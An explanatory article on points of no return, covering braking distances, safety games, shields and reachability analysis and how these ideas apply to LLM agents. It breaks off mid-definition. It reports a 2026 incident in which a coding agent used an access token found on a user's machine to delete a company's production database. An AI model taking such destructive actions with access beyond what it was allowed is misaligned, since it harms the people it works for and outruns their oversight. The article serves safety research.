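# Points of no return before a failure is observed: computing them for controlled systems and estimating them for LLM agents

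## What does it mean that a failure can no longer be avoided?

A point of no return is the first moment at which no action still available to a system can guarantee that it avoids a failure. The failure itself comes later, sometimes much later, and the system may look sound until then. Control engineers and roboticists have long computed these points for vehicles, aircraft and robots, because a safety device triggered by the first sign of damage acts too late. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began looking for similar points in the work of AI agents, which are programs that run commands, edit files and send messages on a computer with little supervision.

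### A car and a wall

A car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall too wide to steer around. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that affects what can happen next, here the car's speed and its distance from the wall. An *action* is what the driver does with the pedals at that moment. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the driver has observed so far, such as "brake fully once the wall is in sight" or "never brake". The *failure set* contains the states that count as a violation, here any state in which the car is at the wall and still moving. The *time horizon* is how long the car has to stay out of the failure set.

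Under full braking the car takes 2.5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 25 metres. In general, a car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. If the car is 24 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s even if the driver brakes fully at once. The car is then in a *doomed state*, one from which no available policy can guarantee staying out of the failure set. At 25 metres it was still in the *safe set*, the states from which some policy can guarantee this. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the wall 1.25 seconds after passing the 25-metre point and is undamaged until then.

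Whether a failure can still be avoided depends on the time horizon. The car at 24 metres can avoid a crash over one second, because full braking uses up only 16 metres of road in that time, but it cannot avoid one over two seconds. Extending the horizon beyond 2.5 seconds doesn't change the answer, because by then a car under full braking has either hit the wall or stopped. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) gives the standard formal definitions. A state is safe if some control signal keeps the system out of the unsafe region for all future time. The "backward reachable tube" for a time T contains every state from which every possible control signal leads into the unsafe region at some moment within T. That moment can differ between control signals. From 24 metres, full braking delays the crash from 1.2 seconds to 2 seconds, and both crashes fall within T if T is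 at least 2 seconds.

A calculation like this is only as good as its description of the state. The braking formula that the University of Idaho teaches to road engineers includes the slope of the road as well as the friction of the tyres, and a 5% downhill grade reduces the car's deceleration by about half a metre per second squared. The car then needs 26.6 metres to stop, so at 26 metres it is safe on the flat but doomed on the hill. Uncertainty about the state also matters. If the driver can't tell whether a flat road is wet, and the car would slow at only 4 m/s² in the wet, a guaranteed stop takes 50 metres. At 40 metres the state is doomed by the definition, but if the road is dry the car can still stop with 15 metres to spare. "Doomed" therefore means that avoiding the crash can no longer be guaranteed, and the crash is certain only if the outcome doesn't depend on chance or on something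 the driver doesn't know.

### Inevitable collision states

Robotics has an older term for the same thing, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the term, defines it as a state from which the robot eventually collides with a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. For its own safety, a robot should therefore never enter one. The paper applies this rule to a robot with limited sensors in a partly unknown place, which must move so that it can still avoid a collision if an unexpected obstacle appears, much as a careful driver slows down in fog.

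LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on robot planning, notes that the region is no larger than the obstacle when a vehicle is at rest, and that it grows with the square of the speed. A car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley is trapped, but it is not in the region, because it can stop and stay where it is. (If the failure set had been "does not get home", failure would have been unavoidable once the car entered the alley, or even earlier.) A small aeroplane that flies into a cave of narrow corridors cannot stop. If no manoeuvre avoids a crash inside, the region includes every state in the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the concept to planes that have to keep moving among mountains.

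These states are much easier to define than to find. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state of a general system lies in the region, and planning programs mostly check only for the obstacles. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* finds that most approximations are either overly conservative or lack a proper guarantee, and instead uses the viability kernel, which is what mathematicians call the safe set.

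### Whose point of no return?

The 25-metre line depends on the car and the road, not on the driver's skill. Once the car has crossed it, no policy can avoid the failure. But people also say "point of no return" when they mean that this particular driver is not going to avoid the failure, or that it is too late for somebody else to step in. These meanings can put the point of no return in different places.

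The distance a particular driver needs to stop is the braking distance plus the distance covered before the brakes come on (University of Idaho, *Stopping Sight Distance*). A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds travels 30 metres in that time and needs 55 in all. The 1.5 seconds is a common estimate for a surprise, such as something moving suddenly into the car's path. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) quotes it from a much-cited review by Green, along with 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events and 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events the driver fully anticipates. The same driver therefore needs only about 40 metres when fully anticipating the event.

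Suppose the wall becomes visible through the fog at 45 metres. A perfect driver would stop with 20 metres to spare, so the state is in the safe set, but the surprised driver hits the wall at nearly 13 m/s. Had the driver's foot already been on the brake, the car would have stopped in time. Predicting what a particular driver will do therefore requires knowing something about the driver as well as the car. Reaction times also vary from one occasion to the next, so the prediction has to be a probability. The *policy-relative point of no return* is accordingly the first moment from which one particular agent, left to itself, fails with a probability above a chosen threshold. Cautious assumptions about the driver move this point much farther from the wall. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, the Texas highway department's guidance for fast roads, assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking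 of only 3.4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 109 metres at 20 m/s.

Now suppose the car drives itself, and a human supervisor in the seat is supposed to take over when something goes wrong. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators, and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 54 metres before the person acts. With braking distance included, the alarm has to sound at least 79 metres from the wall. That distance is optimistic because it uses the average take-over time and assumes full braking from the moment of take-over. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, or another 27 metres.

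The car passes 79 metres, 55 metres and 25 metres, and each is a point of no return for somebody. These points need not come in that order. If the automation has broken down and will never brake, the car is already lost at 200 metres, or at any other distance, unless somebody intervenes. A supervisor can still save it until 79 metres. A warning is useful while the agent can no longer prevent the failure but the supervisor still has time to act. An alarm set for 25 metres would mark the physical limit correctly but would come too late for the supervisor to use.

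### Agents that act through software

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that puts such a model in a loop. The model writes a *tool call*, which is an instruction for software to do something such as run a command, edit a file or send an email. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next call. A run can go on for dozens or hundreds of steps. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that a chatbot's user can discard a wrong answer, whereas the effects of a deleted record or a triggered payment remain after the conversation ends. Such an action early in a run also limits the corrections the agent can make later, and an unchecked assumption at step two affects every later step that relies on it.

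The same terms apply to LLM agents. The state is the contents of the files, databases and mailboxes the agent can reach, the permissions it holds and the transcript so far. The policy is the model together with the program around it, and the failure set might contain every state in which a confidential file has left the company. The calculations used for controlled systems do not apply, because nobody has an equation that describes how the state of a software project changes over time.

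In April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, deleted the production database with one call to the company's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The call, which Abdelwahab reproduces in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog, was a short web request containing an access token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a storage volume. The agent had found the token on the user's machine. A human supervisor usually takes far longer than nine seconds to respond. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models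 Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. That may be fast enough to stop a slow leak, but at PocketOS the supervisor's point of no return came before the agent sent the call.

Software tasks also show a wide gap between what some policy could do and what a particular agent will do. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave a coding agent 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with known fixes. The agent tried each task eight times and failed every attempt on 28 of them. Programmers had solved those 28 tasks, so a successful policy exists, but this agent had almost no chance even at the first step. For tasks the agent sometimes solved, the researchers restarted it from intermediate steps of its failed runs and counted how often it still succeeded. They place the point of no return at the first step from which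 the chance of success stays at or below 15%, with 95% confidence at each step tested.

Their measure also depends on how many of the 100 permitted steps are left. A larger step budget can only remove doomed states for the coding agent, because it has to reach a goal, whereas a longer time horizon can only add them for the car, which has to avoid something. Shen and colleagues found that 31% of the restarted runs ran out of steps, and some of those might have succeeded with a larger budget.

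### Mistakes, irreversible actions and visible failures

Three other moments in a failed run are easy to confuse with the point of no return. One is the first mistake. A driver who looks at a phone 100 metres from the wall has made a mistake, but if the driver looks up at 60 metres and reacts within 1.5 seconds, the car stops with 5 metres to spare. A boulder that drops onto the road 20 metres ahead makes a crash unavoidable without any mistake by the driver. In software, Shen and colleagues asked AI judges to mark the first mistake in ten runs that had succeeded, and the two newest judges each marked a mistake in eight of them. Either those mistakes did no harm or the judges saw mistakes that were not there, so the marks did not show that the task was lost.

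An irreversible action differs from a point of no return. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails are harmless. The driver can press or release the pedals at any time, yet the car still becomes doomed as it moves forward. Shen and colleagues also looked for the decisive step of each failed run, the one at which the agent's chance of success fell furthest. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading something at that step. Reads made up 75% of all steps, so they were about as common at decisive steps as elsewhere. The agent had formed a wrong idea about the bug but left the files unchanged. The point of no return typically came six steps later.

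At PocketOS, the agent's deletion looked irreversible, but whether failure could still be avoided afterward depends on what counts as failure. Abdelwahab writes that a deletion through that route ran immediately, "with no way to undo it", but also that Railway has since recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. If failure means permanent loss of the data, it was still avoidable after the call, because Railway could restore the data even though the agent could not. If an outage counts as failure, the call was enough to cause it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Whether a tool call can be undone therefore depends on arrangements outside the agent, such as the provider's ability to recover deleted data.

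The *visible failure* comes last. It is the first moment when an observer can see that something has gone wrong. For the car, this may be the screech of the tyres or the impact. In a coding run, it is typically an error message or a failing test, and a supervisor who waits for one may wait too long. In seven of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues analysed, no such signal appeared after the agent began to edit the code.

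## How are doomed states computed when a system has finitely many states?

Some systems, such as a lift or a set of traffic lights, have few enough states for a computer to list them all. An exact method then finds every doomed state by working backwards from the failure set. The method needs only a list of the moves possible in each state.

That list has to separate the controller's own moves from everything else that can happen. A *safety game* does this by treating the controller and the environment as two players. The controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set forever. The environment stands for whatever the controller doesn't choose, such as users' actions, hardware faults and chance, and it may pick the worst outcome every time.

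### Working backwards from the failure

In every state, it is either the controller's turn or the environment's, and at least one move is available. The algorithm finds the doomed states by starting with the failure set F and enlarging it in rounds. If it is the environment's turn in a state, the algorithm adds that state when at least one move leads into the set, because the environment can choose that move. If it is the controller's turn, the algorithm adds the state only when every move leads into the set, because the controller then cannot avoid it. The algorithm stops when a round adds no states.

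Write Pre(X) for the states that these two rules pick out for a set X. The calculation is then

D₀ = F

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ Pre(Dᵢ)

and the doomed states are the set D at which the sequence stops growing. This set satisfies D = F ∪ Pre(D), so applying the rules once more gives the same set back. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, and D is the smallest one. Its usual name in game theory is the attractor of the failure set. The sequence has to stop, because every round except the last adds at least one state. *Games on Graphs* (2024) accordingly gives the number of states as an upper limit on the number of rounds.

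Every state left outside D is safe. On the controller's turn, at least one arrow leads to a state outside D, and on the environment's turn, every arrow does, because otherwise the rules would have added the state to D. The controller can therefore avoid failure forever by always choosing a move that stays outside D, which is how *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) constructs a winning policy. This policy depends only on the current state. Dᵢ contains the states from which the environment can force a failure within i moves, so stopping after T rounds gives the doomed states for a time horizon of T moves.

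The calculation can also start with all the acceptable states, as in *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021), and repeatedly remove those from which the controller cannot stay inside the remaining set. The states left at the end form the safe set, the largest set of acceptable states that the controller never has to leave.

A program can avoid rechecking every arrow in every round by keeping a count, for each state where the controller moves, of the arrows that still lead out of the doomed set. When it adds a state to the set, it goes back along the arrows that lead to that state, lowers the counts and adds any state whose count has reached zero. It follows each arrow once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) derives this bound with the same kind of counter.

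The graph itself may be enormous, however. A system of 40 files, each either intact or damaged, has 2⁴⁰ states, more than a trillion. Ramadge and Wonham warned in their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components.

### A database migration worked by hand

An agent has copied a database to a new server and is supposed to delete the original. The copy may be bad, perhaps because some records did not transfer. The agent can test the copy first or delete the original straight away. The environment determines whether the copy is bad and when, if ever, a user asks to restore data. The failure occurs when a user asks for a restore and no good version of the data exists, and nobody notices a problem before then.

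| State | Whose move | Possible moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original present, copy untested | Agent | Test → 2; delete → 5 | Safe |
| 2. Original present, test running | Environment | Copy good → 3; copy bad → 4 | Safe |
| 3. Original present, copy known to be good | Agent | Delete → 7 | Safe |
| 4. Original present, copy known to be bad | Agent | Copy again → 1; delete → 6 | Safe |
| 5. Original gone, copy untested | Environment | Copy good → 7; copy bad → 6 | Doomed (round 2) |
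| 6. Original gone, copy bad | Environment | No request → 6; restore request → 8 | Doomed (round 1) |
| 7. Original gone, copy good | Environment | Anything → 7 | Safe |
| 8. Restore requested, no good data | Nobody | Stays at 8 | Failure set |

The calculation starts from state 8. Round 1 adds state 6, because the environment can send a restore request. Round 2 adds state 5, because the environment can make the copy bad. Round 3 adds nothing, because the only other states with arrows into the set are 1 and 4, and the agent can avoid those arrows by testing the copy in state 1 and making a new one in state 4. The doomed states are therefore 5, 6 and 8.

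A *shield*, or safety filter, checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that could lead to failure. Here it has to block "delete" in states 1 and 4 but can allow it in state 3. Without a shield, an agent that deletes the original before testing the copy passes the point of no return at that moment, although the restore request may come months later. The copy may still turn out to be good, but the agent can no longer guarantee that.

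The game requires only safety, so if every new copy is bad, the agent can cycle through states 1, 2 and 4 forever without losing data or finishing the migration. Engineers who also want the migration finished add the requirement that finishing must always remain possible.

Now suppose the hosting provider keeps a backup for three days after a deletion. On each of those days the agent can test the copy, restore the original from the backup, or wait. Each action takes the whole day, and any restore requested before the backup expires can be completed. After it expires, the system is in state 5, 6 or 7, as before.

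With one day left and a copy known to be bad, the agent can still restore the original and return to state 4, but it must not wait, because waiting leads to state 6. With one day left and an untested copy, waiting leads to state 5. Testing is also unsafe, because the result may be bad and arrives after the backup is gone. The only safe action is to restore the original at once, which returns the agent to state 1. With two or three days left, all three actions are safe, because even a test with a bad result leaves a day to restore the original.

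Deleting an untested original now leads to a safe state, so the shield no longer has to block it. The shield must instead intervene on the last day, when waiting and testing are the fatal moves. A filter that looks only for destructive commands would miss both. The date also depends on how long a repair takes, so if the provider needs two days to restore a database, the agent must start the restore a day earlier.

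### When outcomes have probabilities

The worst-case calculation puts states 5 and 6 in the same class, although the copy in state 5 is probably fine. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that can tell them apart, because it gives the probability of each next state s′ after an action a in state s, written P(s′ | s, a). Let p_T(s) be the highest achievable probability of avoiding failure for T steps from s. It is 0 for every state in the failure set. For any other state,

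p₀(s) = 1

p_T(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{T−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. With no steps left, a state outside the failure set has avoided failure. With T steps left, the best action is the one with the highest average of the values for T−1 steps. A computer can fill in the table one step at a time, and the best action may change as the horizon gets shorter.

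Suppose 2% of copies are bad, a restore request arrives on any given day with probability 1%, and there is no backup. In state 6, where the copy is bad, the chance of avoiding failure is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, over 30 days and 2.6% over a year. In state 5, where nobody has tested the copy, the chance is 99.5% over 30 days and 98.1% over a year, and it never falls below 98%. In state 1 it is 100%, because the agent can test the copy before deleting.

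Whether a state counts as doomed now depends on the threshold as well as the horizon. An operator who requires a 99% chance of avoiding failure would accept state 5 for a month but not for a year. The safety game corresponds to the strictest threshold, 100% over unlimited time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this link to prove that its shield blocks no more than necessary. If the environment can force a failure, it can do so in finitely many moves, and if each of those moves has a probability above zero, so does the failure.

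The percentages above are only as accurate as the 2% and 1% probabilities used to compute them. Small risks also add up. A shield that allows a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps allows a 63% risk over the whole run.

### When the controller cannot see the state

In the migration example, the only hidden fact was whether the copy was good. This was already determined before the deletion, but the model treated it as an outcome determined later by the environment. The two are equivalent for an agent that has not checked the copy, because it has to plan for both cases. Larger systems need a general method, in which the controller tracks the set of states it might be in. After each action, it replaces every state in the set with that state's possible successors, and after each observation, it removes the states that are inconsistent with what it observed. The backward calculation then runs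 on these sets, and a set counts as a failure if it contains any failure state.

A set can be doomed even if every state in it is safe. Suppose an agent has two backups, one of them corrupt, and must delete one today because the disk is full. If the agent knew which was corrupt, it would delete that one and lose nothing. Without that knowledge, either choice may destroy the only good backup. A test that identified the corrupt backup would split the set into two safe sets.

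The number of sets to consider can grow exponentially. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so 30 states can produce more than a billion. Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that a control problem of this type is easy when the controller sees every event and intractable in general when it does not. For the probabilistic models with hidden states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* cites a proof that finding a policy that is certain to avoid failure and reaches its goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. The same paper reports that methods based on satisfiability solvers, programs that search for a consistent set of true-or-false choices, still scale well in practice.

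### Detecting faults and predicting them

Engineers study whether an observer who cannot see a system's state can tell that something has already gone wrong. They study this for *discrete-event systems*, which change state only when separate events occur, such as a part arriving or a machine failing. The observer can see some events but not others, and faults are among the hidden ones. According to a software guide from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), a system is *diagnosable* if an observer can detect any fault with certainty after a limited number of further events. Sampath and colleagues first studied this property in 1995.

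In the guide's FAU example, a system can produce the same signal whether or not a fault has occurred, so a single signal leaves the observer with two possible explanations. Two signals in a row can only follow a fault, and a faulty system is bound to produce them, so the system is diagnosable. The usual observer, called a diagnoser, tracks every possible explanation and can grow exponentially. Lecture notes by Schmidt, of Çankaya University, cite faster, polynomial-time tests from 2001 and 2002. They compare only two runs at a time, one with the fault and one without, and check whether the two can remain indistinguishable to the observer forever.

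A diagnosis comes after the fault, so it prevents the failure only if enough time remains for a repair. In the migration with a three-day backup, the agent can still repair a bad copy if it discovers the problem within two days of the deletion. If the discovery takes a week, the data are gone, even though the system is just as diagnosable.

*Predictability* is the stronger property that an observer can know of a fault before it happens. *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* extends it from single events to patterns of events. A pattern is predictable if the observer can always infer it before the system completes it, and the paper's test for this takes polynomial time in the number of states. For example, a disk's crashes are predictable if it always reports two read errors before it crashes and never reports two otherwise, but not if it sometimes crashes without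 warning. The definition assumes that the system runs by itself, with no controller trying to prevent the fault, so such a prediction is close to the policy-relative point of no return, except that the observer must be certain the fault will happen.

A *runtime monitor* checks a single run against a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety rule as one where every run that breaks the rule has a beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. An *anticipatory monitor* reports at the end of the shortest such beginning, which may come before the violation. For the car approaching the wall, a monitor given the braking distance would report as soon as the car passed the 25-metre line.

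In the database example, such a monitor can report much too late. Even when the original is gone and the copy is bad, there is still an acceptable continuation in which nobody ever asks for a restore, so the monitor would not report until somebody asked for one. To get an earlier warning, an engineer can change the rule to "a good version of the data always exists", which is broken on entry to state 6. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the original rule and have the monitor report when the controller can no longer guarantee it, which is already the case in state 5.

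*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) builds a monitor of this second type. In its smallest example, a circuit's wrong output leads to a state in which the next input alone decides whether a failure follows. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it can't prevent the failure from that state, and the monitor reports the earlier wrong output as the error. *Detecting errors before reaching them* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Mang, 2000) had already applied the idea to model checking, in which a program searches the states of a design for violations. Its method stops at the first state where an error is no longer preventable, which may be many steps before the error occurs. This saves time and memory when the design is faulty.

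Software researchers also use "doomed" in a stricter sense, for a piece of code that fails no matter what state it starts in (*Doomed program points*).

### From supervisors to shields

Shields grew out of two research fields that *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) describes as largely separate. One began in control engineering in 1987 with Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, which studied a "supervisor" that watches a machine's events and can forbid some of them. For instance, it can stop a robot from picking up a part, but it can't forbid a breakdown. A set of permitted runs is *controllable* if no event outside the supervisor's power can turn a permitted run into a forbidden one. The task is to find the largest controllable set that contains only runs the engineer would accept. Their companion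 paper, *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed that this set is the largest fixed point of an operation that the designer can repeat until nothing changes. For a machine with m states and a specification with n, this takes at most mn repetitions, according to the 1989 survey.

The survey illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each animal has its own one-way doors, and the supervisor can close all of them except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The method computes the least restrictive supervisor that meets these requirements. This supervisor initially allows either animal to leave its room, but once one has left, it shuts the other in.

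In the other field, computer scientists wanted to derive a correct program automatically from a description of what it should do. In the late 1980s several of them argued that, for a program that keeps responding to its surroundings, this amounts to finding a winning strategy in a game against the environment. Ehlers and colleagues later proved that the basic supervisory control problem reduces to a problem in this field.

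Bloem and colleagues introduced the shield in 2015 for computer hardware too complex to verify. They left the design unchanged and attached a small component, the shield, that enforces a few critical rules. In one example, the design controls the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for an interval before green switches from one road to the other. The shield lets permitted outputs through and replaces forbidden ones. Their tool generated this shield in a fraction of a second. Earlier safety mechanisms could halt a program or hold back its actions, but a hardware shield has to respond immediately.

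Alshiekh and colleagues applied the shield to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program tries bad actions as it learns, so it needs protection from the start. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the program chooses it. It computes the doomed states from an *abstraction*, a reduction of the environment to a small set of states, and works without information about how the program learns.

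One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full, because up to 6 litres could flow in with nothing flowing out before the valve can be closed.

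In their simulated car, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In an underwater video game, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. These are small tests with simple safety rules, and the reported times to compute a shield were all about two seconds or less.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to Markov decision processes. More recent papers include *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The second addresses the need for somebody to supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach.

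The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real system might do. Alshiekh and colleagues count any event outside the model as a win for the controller, so their guarantee no longer holds after one occurs. If the pipe into the water tank could deliver 3 litres per second, more than the model allows, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could be overflowing three seconds later.

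## How are they computed for systems that move continuously?

A car's speed and its distance from a wall can take any value, so a computer cannot list the car's states one by one. The driver can also change the pressure on the brake at any instant, so there is no separate "previous move" from which to work backwards. Engineers instead describe such a system by how fast its state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

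Here x is the state, u is the control, and f gives the rate of change of each number in the state. For the car, the state is the distance s and the speed v, and the control is the braking b, between 0 and 8 m/s². The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −b.

### The viability kernel and Nagumo's condition

The safe set owes its other name, the viability kernel, to viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s onward. Let K be the set of acceptable states, meaning all those outside the failure set. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, define the kernel for a time horizon T as

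Viab(K) = { x₀ ∈ K : some control u(·) keeps x(t) in K for all t from 0 to T }

The dot in u(·) means that u is a whole plan over time rather than a single action. Engineers have used such kernels to keep aircraft from stalling and to control the depth of anaesthesia.

To find out whether a system can stay inside a given set, it is enough to examine the boundary, because a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave. Mitio Nagumo proved the theorem behind this test in 1942, for systems without a control. With a control, the condition is that at each boundary point some allowed velocity must not point outward. If the set S has a smooth boundary and n(x) is the arrow that points straight out of it at x, the condition reads

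for every x on the boundary of S, some allowed u gives n(x) · f(x, u) ≤ 0

The product is positive when the state is moving out of S, zero when it is moving along the boundary, and negative when it is moving inward. A corner has no single outward arrow, so the general version requires f(x, u) to lie in the tangent cone, which contains the directions that do not lead straight out of S. The theorem also assumes that S includes its boundary and that f is well behaved.

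Suppose a driver wants to stay at least one second away from the wall, so that s ≥ v. On the boundary, where s = v, the distance to the wall shrinks at the rate v, while the required distance shrinks at the rate b. The car can keep to the one-second rule only if b is at least v, which is impossible above 8 m/s. A car at 12 m/s and 12 metres from the wall can still stop, because it needs only 9 metres, but it has to break the rule before it stops.

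The set s ≥ v²/16, which comes from the braking formula, passes the test. When the car brakes at rate b, the required distance v²/16 shrinks at the rate vb/8. Under full braking, this equals v, the rate at which the remaining distance s shrinks, so a car on the boundary moves along it. Any weaker braking takes the car across. The set is the largest set of acceptable states that passes the test, so it is the viability kernel.

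### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Most systems have no such formula. In 1994 Patrick Saint-Pierre published an algorithm that approximates the kernel by replacing the continuous states with a grid of points and continuous time with short steps. It then removes points much as the method for finite systems does:

1. Start with every grid point in K.
2. For each remaining point and each control, compute where the system would be one step later.
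3. Remove the point if none of these destinations lies close enough to a remaining point.
4. Repeat until a pass removes nothing.

A destination usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm has to accept grid points within some radius of it. Saint-Pierre chose a radius that covers both this rounding and the error from treating the velocity as constant during a step. As a result, the algorithm never removes a point that is truly safe, but it may keep some that are doomed. The result converges to the true kernel as the grid and time steps become finer, but an engineer using any actual grid has to add a safety margin.

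### The value of a state

Saint-Pierre's algorithm gives a yes or a no for each point. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, named after an equation from classical mechanics, gives a number. It starts from a margin function l(x), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, and which usually measures the distance to it. For the car, l is the distance s, which becomes negative if the car continues past the face of the wall. The value of a state at time t is the smallest margin along the best trajectory up to the end of the horizon, T:

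V(x, t) = max over u(·) of [ min over τ from t to T of l(x(τ)) ]

The minimum gives the value at the worst moment of a trajectory, and the maximum is taken over controls to find the one whose worst moment is least bad. If V is negative, every control leads to failure at some moment, so the state is doomed. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) therefore identifies the viability kernel with the states where V ≥ 0. Some other papers count V = 0 as unsafe, which changes only how states on the boundary are classified.

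The car's best control is full braking, which uses up v²/16 metres of road. Over a long horizon the value is therefore

V = s − v²/16

At 20 m/s, V is 15 at 40 metres from the wall, 0 at the 25-metre line and −1 at 24 metres, where the car would need one more metre than it has to stop. Over a horizon of one second, the value at 24 metres is 24 − 16 = 8, because the car covers 16 metres in that second while braking.

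For a system without such a formula, a computer finds V by working backwards from the end of the horizon, where no time is left and V equals l. At each earlier step, V is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the controller can reach at the next step. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses this recursion. The backward method for finite systems does the same with only two values, safe and doomed.

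As the steps become shorter, the recursion turns into a *variational inequality*:

min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The smaller of the two terms is zero, so neither can be negative and at least one must be zero. Since l − V cannot be negative, the value V never exceeds the present margin l. This is because the worst margin over the horizon can be no better than the present one. The other term is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory under the best control. The gradient ∇V is the slope of V with respect to the state, so ∇V · f is the change due to the state's motion, while ∂V/∂t is the change due to the shrinking horizon. If the worst moment still lies ahead, the best control holds V constant and this rate is zero. If the worst moment is now, V equals l and the rate may be positive, because the system can move away from danger.

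Without the term l − V, only the margin at the final moment would matter, so a trajectory that entered the failure set and then left it would count as safe. *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme* (Molu, Abraham and Herbert, 2022) uses an equivalent form that caps the rate of change at zero, and describes the effect as "freezing" a trajectory once it has failed.

For the car, ∇V · f = −v + vb/8. At 20 m/s, V stays constant under full braking, falls by 10 metres per second under half braking and by 20 with no braking. A driver who starts 40 metres from the wall at this speed has 15 metres to spare. Without braking, the driver uses them up in 0.75 seconds, when the car is 25 metres from the wall.

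The slope of V also determines the safest action, which is the one that makes ∇V · f largest. A shield can leave the driver in control while V is well above zero and apply the safest action when V nears zero. Choi and colleagues note that this switching can be jerky and is sensitive to errors in the computed slope. This is one reason engineers also use control barrier functions, whose limits tighten gradually.

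### Brakes that may weaken

A disturbance d enters the calculation as a second player, as the environment does in a safety game. It can stand for wind, another vehicle or an error in the model. The rate of change becomes f(x, u, d), and the second term of the variational inequality becomes

∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

This version is named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of such games. The disturbance may react to the controller's current action but may not use knowledge of the controller's later actions.

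Suppose the disturbance can remove up to a quarter of the car's braking at any time. In the worst case the car slows at only 6 m/s², so V = s − v²/12 and the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 25 metres to 33.3 metres. The state at 30 metres and 20 m/s is now doomed, although the car would stop with 5 metres to spare if its brakes worked fully.

If the brakes can weaken for only one second in total, the worst time is right at the start, because the car then carries the extra speed for the rest of the way. It covers 17 metres in that second and another 12.25 metres braking to a stop from 14 m/s, so the boundary lies at 29.25 metres. The calculation now has to track how much of the second is left as well as distance and speed, so the grid needs a third axis.

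### What a "backward reachable tube" contains

A disturbance also enters the definition of the *backward reachable tube*, the usual name for the set of doomed states in papers on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, define it for a failure set F as

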